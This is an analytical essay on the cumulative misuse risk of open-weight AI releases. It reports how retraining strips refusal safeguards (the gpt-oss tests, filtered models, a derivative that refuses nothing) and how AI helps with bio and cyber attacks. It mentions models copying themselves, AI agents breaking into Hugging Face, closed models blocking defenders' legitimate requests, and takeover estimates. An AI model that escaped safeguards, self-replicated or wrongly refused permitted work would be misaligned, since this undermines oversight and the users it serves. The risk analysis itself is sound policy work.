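| Acquiring the skill | Depends on how much the model can teach that people couldn't learn otherwise |
| Obtaining materials | Small: a model can give advice, but suppliers can still refuse to sell |
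| Carrying out the attack | Small: a model can help with planning, but physical mistakes and bad luck remain |

Suppose that 20 people a year want to carry out such an attack and have access to a capable closed model. One in ten gets past its safeguards, one in 20 of those acquires the skill, one in ten of those obtains the materials, and one in ten of those succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001 a year. If publication lets all 20 people past the safeguards, the figure rises to 0.01 a year, or about one attack a century.

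These numbers are invented, but they show that publication adds less risk when the closed model's safeguards are weaker. If half of the 20 people could already get past those safeguards, publication would only double the risk.

The calculation also treats each attacker as working alone. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups: ordinary users who rely on existing tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced groups with expertise and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. Ordinary users can skip the safeguards step by downloading a model that a professional team has already altered, but laboratory skill and materials are much harder to pass on than a file.

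### How long safeguards last

A developer can build safeguards into the weights themselves, usually by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. But Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can therefore only hope to make removal slow and expensive. Even this has proved difficult, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well such defences work in practice as a key gap in the evidence. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removal matters more in larger models, because the difference in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with size.

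Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and then trained several models from scratch. Their stricter filter took out 8% to 9% of all documents, including many harmless ones. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with the other safeguards the team tested.

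The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and the team did not try to make them competitive with the best models of their size, so filtering might work differently in a leading model.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the main result. They retested two of the same models and concluded that filtering may have added little or no lasting resistance. Their runs were much shorter than 10,000 steps, so the results don't establish how much filtering slows a long attempt. But a developer could not safely treat filtering as a permanent barrier.

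According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering can help with cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The researchers retrained the model to comply with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

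The retrained model was slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

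According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the weights. The built-in refusals had failed completely in the tests, so the case for release depended on the model's limited abilities. That case weakens as models become more capable. Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small steps can add up over a series of releases.

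OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the reduction. The two did about equally well on biology, which shows that a developer can filter data without getting much protection. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can probably learn most of a subject from half of the available text.

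The tests also give a rare estimate of how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues calculated that the model would need about 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker who searches public code for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, but one who attacks a live system can't do this as easily, because the failures may alert its defenders. Attackers using the same model can therefore reach a much larger N for some kinds of misuse than for others.

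### Whether AI supplies the skill

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use leading AI models with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

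Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. AI in mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices somewhat in the laboratory without transforming what they could do.

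AI helps more with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A model that does well on such tests may still be of little help with hands-on lab work.

Some biologists think that people take too much comfort from this gap. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of each group learned to grow cells. An attacker could also practise for much longer than eight weeks.

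On the other hand, the participants had free use of a fully equipped laboratory. Most would-be attackers would have to find one, along with the materials, without arousing suspicion. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and newer ones may teach more effectively.

### How many people would try

Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and fewer have the means. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists six attributes that determine what an attacker can do: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An open-weight model might make up for some missing knowledge or technical skill. It does much less for someone who gives up after a month, or who has no money or laboratory.

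Even groups with most of these advantages can fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. The cult did kill people with a chemical weapon in 1995.

We can't tell from past failures how much AI would have helped. A capable model might have corrected a group's misunderstanding of the science, but it might have made little difference to a group that failed because of careless work or internal quarrels. Even if attempts are rare, the risk isn't negligible, because one success could kill millions. Two attempts a year, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of starting a pandemic, give about a 0.1% chance of a pandemic each year.

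### Greenblatt's estimate

The best-known public estimate of this danger is based on an annual chance close to 0.1%. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt expects that releasing such models with open weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than keeping them closed with good safeguards.

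The average comes from a small chance of a huge disaster, so most years might have no deaths. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and thinks open-weight models at this level would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 30 million × 0.1% is only 30,000 expected deaths a year.

If each pandemic kills 30 million people, the annual chance of one would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or one extra pandemic every 300 years, to reach 100,000 expected deaths a year. That is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". A smaller rise would be enough if the average pandemic were deadlier. For example, if nine in ten of the extra pandemics kill 30 million people and one in ten kills 400 million, the average is 67 million deaths. A rise of 0.15 percentage points would then bring the expected toll to about 100,000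 a year.

Greenblatt says the possible harm has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme events contribute much of the total. One early attack could also inspire others, as mass shootings seem to do in the United States, so the attempts might not be independent. The figure of 100,000 is therefore possible, but it depends on assumptions about extreme cases that Greenblatt doesn't state. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

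According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues found a fivefold benefit from AI. Doubling a risk adds an amount equal to the original risk, so on this forecast Greenblatt's figure would require the annual chance of a human-caused pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 to be more than 0.1% already. A fivefold benefit is also well above the 1.4-fold estimate for mid-2025 models.

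Experience cannot settle the question soon. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it couldn't rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 had reached roughly this level. Open-weight models were about a year behind at the time, so comparable ones are probably public by now. But if such models add 0.33 percentage points to the annual risk, there is still a 97% chance that ten years will pass without an extra pandemic.

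The risk might be easier to reduce at other steps. Greenblatt thinks filtering virology out of the training data might cut it by a factor of two or three. Much stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of it, at least until models can help design new weapons.

### Whether such releases could still save lives

Despite the estimate, Greenblatt thinks releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because it might reduce the even larger risk of AI systems taking control from humanity. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and related disasters to kill perhaps 20% of all people on average. Researchers outside AI companies can study an open-weight model's internal workings and retrain it freely, which may help them make later systems safer. Open releases also show the public what AI can do.

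On these numbers, a small benefit would be enough. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Preventing one in 16,000 of those deaths would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of expected deaths from biological attacks.

But an increase of one part in 16,000 would double the harm instead of cancelling it. Open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably harmful, and they give advanced abilities to groups that could not have built such a model. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether open weights raise or lower the larger risk overall, and there is little evidence about that.

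One reply to Greenblatt's post points out that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could publish only small models and keep most of the research benefit. Greenblatt agreed that further releases might make almost no difference, but expected researchers to use somewhat larger models over time. Giving outside researchers better access to closed models would also reduce the benefit of publishing weights.

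Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, and describes them as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. Greenblatt expects open weights to do more harm than good once models can greatly speed up AI research or can copy and sustain themselves. Since the post appeared, open-weight models have copied themselves between machines in laboratory tests, so the second condition may soon be met.

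### Misuse that has already happened

Some misuse requires far fewer steps than a biological attack. An offender can make synthetic images of child sexual abuse without a laboratory, rare materials or physical access to a victim. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024.

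The IWF cautions that these totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so production may not have grown as fast as the totals. But its analysts also saw offenders adopt several new open-source video models as soon as they came out in 2025, and the IWF thinks these models may have contributed to the rise. The harm can last for years because many of the images show real children, including victims of earlier abuse.

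Skill still matters, since the IWF says some of the methods take months to master, but offenders get around this by helping one another. IWF researchers saw them trade and jointly develop custom models on the dark web (Euronews, 2026). One skilled offender can therefore raise the chance of success for many others, as can a professional team that publishes a model without safeguards.

Criminals also use open-weight models to break into computers, as in the attacks on South Korean banks. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions of open-weight models that people had trained specifically for malicious tasks.

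The rise in abuse videos fits colonization pressure, the number of different species that people introduce, better than propagule pressure. Offenders already had image models they could copy without limit. The number of videos jumped after developers released a new type of model, which offenders could use to make a kind of abuse material the IWF had rarely seen before.

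## What happens to the risk after weights are published

Released animals either breed or die within a few years, so a failed release ends. A published model has no such endpoint, and an offender who downloaded a video model in 2025 can still run it now. Its per-introduction chance of lasting harm, p, also keeps changing, because people build better tools around the same weights and defenders strengthen the systems that a misused model would attack.

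### Why nobody can undo publication

Stored weights resemble the dormant seeds in a plant's seed bank, because new copies can start running years after the last running copy has stopped. Unlike seeds, which sprout on their own in suitable conditions, a stored model does nothing until a person or another AI system starts it.

Seed banks also run down, because seeds rot, get eaten or sprout. Land managers who kill every plant before it sets new seed will eventually exhaust the bank. Running a model doesn't use up the copy, and anyone who has one can back it up in case a disk fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used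 Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

People sometimes eradicate invasive species. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* describes one success and cites an analysis by Rejmánek and Pitcairn of 53 infestations of 18 pest species. Eradication worked about half the time when the infestation covered 0.1 to 1 hectare, and about a quarter of the time when it covered 100 to 1,000 hectares. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* found that campaigns were likely to succeed if they began within about four years of a species' arrival or detection, and unlikely to if they began later.

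For weights, the equivalent of the infested area is the number of places that hold a copy. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that no copy survives is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. The people who refuse would probably include those who want the model for something harmful. According to the beetle study, eradication also works better when the invader is easy to find at low numbers, but a file on a private disk is almost impossible to find. The programming blogger at jyn.dev expects that if governments banned websites from hosting a model, it would reappear on file-sharing sites.

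Removing running copies is a more realistic goal. Defenders might shut down every member of a self-sustaining AI population, as land managers can clear a field of weeds. They would then have to watch for anyone restarting it from stored weights.

### How an old model becomes more dangerous

Tests before release measure what a model can do with the tools and computing power testers have at the time, and they can miss some of that. For example, AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do in cyberattacks, because it didn't look for the setup in which each model performs best.

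Further training can add much more. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Both start from the same base model, and all of the improvement came from later training, according to *GLM-5.3*, the company's page for the newer model. It gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks from real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
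| ExploitGym: attack tasks solved within two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0: hard tasks on a computer's command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |

The model became only a little better at finding flaws but two to four times as good at exploiting them. Judging GLM-5.2 by its CyberGym score would have missed most of what further training could add. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports Z.ai's statement that cyber ability grew faster than the company expected, although it had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

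Z.ai did this training itself, and few outsiders have comparable data, skill and computing power. Extra training also doesn't always help this much. When OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss more training in cybersecurity in 2025, it barely improved. A developer would have to try such training before release to get any idea of how much outsiders could gain from it, but outsiders may later have better methods.

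More computing power can also improve results without any change to the weights. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a test of GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, on hacking tasks. The model first succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. Researchers then reran the failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the task length at which it succeeded half the time rose to 10.5 hours. Part of that gain may come from having a second try, but attackers can also try again.

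As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford such budgets. An estimate on jyn.dev puts the hardware needed to run GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper and faster model from the same family, at $5,000 to $15,000. One user got about 20 tokens a second from a $6,000 graphics processor. At that speed, writing 10 million tokens would take about six days. Within roughly a week of the model's release, another group published a version that, by the group's own account, refused none of the harmful requests in a standard test.

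Better supporting software has a similar effect, as Guan and colleagues showed with the worm they built. None of these improvements requires work from the original developer, so p can rise long after the developer has moved on to other models.

### How defenders reduce the risk

A model can attack software only by exploiting its flaws. If defenders use a stronger model to find and fix every flaw that an older model can find, the older model becomes useless against that software, at least until programmers introduce new flaws.

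In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of organisations that maintain important software Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before.

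Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes from this work that defenders can now "win, decisively". Until now, browser makers had tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. If Mozilla is right, p could fall a long way for attacks on well-maintained software.

But fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Many reports were recent, so Anthropic expected more fixes soon. But some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies that repaired their own code were faster, using another Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

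Users then have to install the fix. According to jyn.dev, this is the hard part, because critical systems may need an engineer on site or a slow, staged update to avoid an outage. A repaired version of Linux also doesn't protect a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012.

Publishing a fix can raise the risk for anyone who is slow to install it, because attackers can study the change to learn where the flaw was. Building an attack this way used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them without help. An open-weight model can now do this too. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases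 for roughly $1,000 each.

That same month, so many serious flaws became public that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, but expects the number of reported flaws to keep rising for a long time. So p may rise before it falls, especially for organisations that update slowly.

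### How far open models are behind

Old weights also lose their advantage as defenders get better models. How soon this happens depends partly on the gap between open and closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match leading closed models' earlier scores. In early December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May, using an index that combines many tests.

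The gap seems somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, based on two results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up.

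Open models won't necessarily match each new ability after the average lag. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Defenders may also have more time than the published gap, because companies can give them a closed model before selling it to everyone.

These estimates compare the best models available at a given time. A model that is four months behind when its developer publishes it will be 16 months behind a year later unless somebody improves it. But stronger closed models reduce p only if someone uses them to strengthen defences.

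### Whether a six-month lead is enough

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that closed models' lead over open-weight models would limit the danger of open-weight AI taking over. He estimates the lead at about six months and expects it to last, as it has for several years. If closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably acted as people intended, and open-weight models were dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people, prepare defences and plan a strategy. Alexander thinks the defenders would still have the advantage after that.

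He accepts that nobody yet knows how to align AI. If companies don't solve that problem, the lead closed models have over open ones offers no protection, because the closed models would be the first able to take over. Open weights would then add less to the danger, but people could not rely on closed models for an honest warning.

Someone must also act on the warning. If governments respond only after a first disaster, as Alexander expects, they might waste most of the six months. Companies can start sooner, as Mozilla did, but many essential systems belong to organisations with less money and fewer engineers.

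How much six months helps depends on how fast owners fix vulnerable systems. If they fix half of the remaining ones every three months, a quarter are still vulnerable after six months. If fixing half takes a year, about 71% are still vulnerable after six months, and about 84% after the 93 days in Raschka's latest comparison. Browsers may be close to the fast case, and power grids and hospitals to the slow one.

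Biological defences are slower still. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. A closed model might shorten the design work, but people would still have to run trials, build factories and vaccinate the public. Six months might be enough to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, if governments were willing to require them.

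For deliberate misuse, Alexander relies less on the lead than on the reaction to a first small attack. He points out that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one. He also expects AI to make attacks more frequent as it makes them deadlier, so a minor attack would probably come before a catastrophic one. That is plausible, but a list of past attacks is weak evidence about attackers who would have an AI model to correct their mistakes.

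Lead time hardly helps against synthetic child abuse images, because making them doesn't depend on a flaw that someone could repair in advance. Better detection can help websites remove the images, but it can't prevent an offender from making them at home.

### When defenders need open weights

Open weights can also help the people under attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a language model helped the company detect the attack by picking out real warnings from the daily noise in its security data (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Staff then had AI agents examine more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, find which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

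The company's staff first tried leading closed models for the analysis, which required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data from leaving the company.

In this case, an open-weight model helped after closed ones refused. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. The company's business is hosting open models, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them, but its account is specific about what failed and why.

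Closed models could fill part of this need. By May 2026, Anthropic had begun to let approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions. A company that arranged this before an attack might not have been locked out, but it would still have had to send its data to an outside provider, which some victims can't or won't do.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. They can both be right, because Hugging Face had engineers who could deploy a large model during an emergency and most hospitals do not. The same weights might therefore lower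 p for attacks on technology companies and raise it for attacks on hospitals.

### Adding up the years

Because people can use a published model indefinitely, its total risk depends on how p and the number of introductions, N, change over time. Suppose there are 1,000 independent introductions in the first year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting harm. The expected number of harms that year is 0.1. If defences then halve p every year and N stays at 1,000, the yearly figures are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. However long this continues, the total never exceeds

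0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.2

The chance of at least one harm, ever, is about 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. If N doubles every year while p halves, the two changes cancel out, and every year adds another 0.1:

| Years since publication | Expected harms, N constant | Chance of at least one | Expected harms, N doubling | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 14% | 0.2 | 18% |
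| 5 | 0.19 | 18% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 18% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 30 | 0.20 | 18% | 3.0 | 95% |

In the second case, harm becomes certain in the long run. The chance that one introduction causes no harm is 1 − p, which is at most e^(−p). Multiplying over all the introductions, the chance of no harm at all is at most e^(−T), where T is the expected total number of harms. As T grows without limit, that chance shrinks to zero. N can't double every year for 30 years, since it would pass 500 billion introductions a year, but ten years of doubling would bring it to only 512,000.

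More generally, if N is multiplied by g each year and p by d, the total is finite only when gd is below one, and it then equals the first year's figure divided by 1 − gd. If N grows by 50% a year while p halves, gd is 0.75 and the total is 0.4, which gives a 33% chance of at least one harm.

The calculation also shows that the lack of a recall matters more when N is growing. With N constant, a developer who could withdraw every copy after one year would cut the total from 0.2 to 0.1. With N doubling, the same recall would prevent almost all of the long-run risk.

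A steady halving of p is optimistic. If better tools double p in the second year before it starts to halve, the total expected harms with N constant rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the chance of at least one harm rises from 18% to 39%. If p instead halves towards a floor of one in 100,000, because some systems never get repaired, the model adds about 0.01 expected harms every year for as long as people use it. Over a century, the chance of at least one harm would reach about 69%.

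N for a single model probably peaks and then declines as users move to newer ones, which keeps the total down, but N for open-weight AI as a whole may keep growing for years. Each new model also starts with its own p, so the average p across old and new models might not fall, even if the p of every existing model halves each year.

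## What the comparison implies for decisions to release weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually asks how dangerous that one model is, but everyone else faces the combined risk from all the models developers have published.

### A budget for many releases

Suppose governments want to keep the chance of some catastrophe below 1% over the next 100 releases. If the releases are independent and equally risky, the chance for each one must be below 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.01%. A developer who accepted a 1% chance for a single model would reach the limit meant for all 100. If every release carried a 1% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

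N is the number of published models, so p has to cover everything that people ever do with a model, including with its derivatives. In the earlier example where defences halved the risk every year, only half of the total risk fell in the first year. A developer who counted only that year would underestimate the model's share of the budget by half.

The budget works even if the releases aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For a hundred releases at 0.01% each, the combined risk is therefore at most 1%. If the models share flaws, the true figure is probably lower and the budget is stricter than it needs to be.

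The releases don't need equal shares of the risk budget either. Suppose 90 of the 100 models are small and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe. Together they use less than 0.01 percentage points of the 1% budget, which leaves almost 0.1% for each of the other ten. Restricting the small models would take a lot away from their users and free almost none of the budget.

The main difficulty is measuring p, the probability that a single release leads to a catastrophe. Showing from the record alone that p is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent releases without a catastrophe, by the rule of three. Developers can test some of the steps that lead to harm, but their final estimate of p will be a judgement. Even a rough figure is better than the words "very unlikely", which could mean 1% or 0.001%.

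Giving each developer its own risk budget would not keep the combined risk low. If each of the 270 organisations on Interconnects' list of notable models kept its total risk of causing a catastrophe to 1%, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be about 93%.

### Marginal risk and similar models

A different approach is to ask what a release adds to the risk that already exists. Kapoor and colleagues set out this marginal-risk test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The test guards against blaming a model for help that a criminal could have found with a search engine. But Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically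 with the alternatives.

A long series of releases can also pass the test one at a time even if nobody would have approved them together, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose the annual chance of some harm is 1%, and each release raises it by a twentieth of its current level. Few people would object to a rise from 1% to 1.05%, but the annual chance is 2.7% after 20 such releases and 11.5% after 50. Each assessor sees only a small increase because the comparison starts from the level of risk after the previous release. Assessors could avoid this by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025.

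US export rules for AI models once used a moving baseline. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rules exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones. Each more capable open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The government never enforced these rules and formally rescinded them in November 2026.

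Marginal risk also supports the common argument that withholding one model changes little when similar ones are available. There are many similar models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put it within one generation of the leading American models. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business, anywhere, could download and run.

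But GLM-5.2 was not a full replacement, since AISI found it four to seven months behind leading closed models in cyber ability. If an equivalent open model would appear six months later anyway, withholding a model still prevents six months of added risk, though that is much less than the risk over the model's lifetime.

The argument can also mislead a group of developers who all rely on it. Suppose releasing either of two similar models would raise the annual chance of harm from 1% to 2%, and releasing both would raise it to 2.1%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points if the other developer releases its own. But if both withhold their models, they avoid the full 1.1-point increase. A rule or agreement that covers both developers can therefore reduce the risk far more than either could alone.

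A criminal who already has a capable model gains little from a second one, but a model from an unrelated developer may have its own hidden flaw. A marginal-risk test that compares only abilities would miss that added risk.

### Harms that add up and harms that need happen only once

Suppose the expected number of successful attacks, Np, is five. If attacks succeed independently, the chance of at least one success is 99%. Halving the number of introductions, N, lowers that chance only to 92%, so an opponent of restrictions can correctly say that they barely change whether any attack succeeds. A supporter can also correctly reply that they prevent two or three of the five successful attacks on average.

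| Expected successes before and after halving N | Chance of at least one, before | Chance of at least one, after | Successes prevented on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2.5 | 99% | 92% | 2.5 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 63% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.05 |

For harms that add up, such as break-ins or synthetic abuse videos, the average number prevented matters most. Halving N prevents about half of the damage, whatever N was to begin with.

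Some harms, such as a permanent loss of human control to AI, need to happen only once, so the relevant measure is the chance of the harm happening at least once. If Np is five, N would have to fall by about 98% to bring that chance below 10%, but if Np is 0.1, halving N roughly halves the chance. Restrictions therefore do most to prevent an irreversible harm while the risk is still low, which is also when there is least evidence to justify them.

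A pandemic fits partly in both groups. One would be terrible, but a second would add many deaths, so reducing the expected number from five to 2.5 would be well worth doing.

Delaying the first success also has some value, even when it is almost certain to happen. If five successes are expected over ten years at a steady rate, the first comes after two years on average. Halving the rate raises that average to four years. The extra time helps most if people use it to lower p, the chance that each introduction succeeds.

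### Comparing the levers

Governments and developers can try to reduce N, p or both:

| Lever | What it changes | Effect on weights already public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer or later releases | The number of new models, or when people get them | None | Other developers may publish similar models |
| Safer weights | p for one model and its derivatives | None | Further training can undo most safeguards |
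| Limits on hosting | N, mainly among casual users | Some | Determined users keep copies or find them elsewhere |
| Limits on computing power | Who can train leading models or run the largest ones | Some, for the largest models | Small models run on ordinary hardware |
| Stronger defences | p for attacks with any model | Large, where defences exist | Progress is slow and uneven |

The choice between stopping releases and strengthening defences depends on how much of the risk comes from models that are already public. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes over the next ten years is one, with 0.6 from existing open models and 0.4 from future ones. Stopping all new releases would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe from 63% to 45%. Defences that halved p for every model would lower it to 39% and let people keep the benefits of new releases.

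If existing models account for 0.1 and future ones for 0.9, stopping releases lowers the chance to 9.5%, while the same defences lower it only to 39%. This second case may be more realistic because models are becoming more capable, but nobody has measured the split between existing and future models.

Bengio and colleagues list defences that would help against several kinds of attack. Companies can check orders for synthetic DNA, and organisations can keep offline backups and divide their networks so that an intruder can't reach everything. There is little evidence of how well such measures work against harms involving AI. No single company has much reason to pay for them, because the benefits are spread so widely. The UK's AI Security Institute funded projects to protect society from AI-related harm with grants of up to £4 million in total, whereas private investors put $33.9 billion into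 generative AI in 2024.

Delaying a release can give defenders time to repair vulnerable systems. Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, it let vetted security partners evaluate the model and then gave wider access through its own service, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai. If owners repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems every three months, they would repair about 10% of them during a two-week delay like Z.ai's.

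Developers might also make the weights less dangerous. One way is to filter the training data. Researchers are also trying to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the published files. So far they have shown this only in small models. If it worked in large ones, a developer could withhold much of what makes a model dangerous while still publishing most of its useful abilities.

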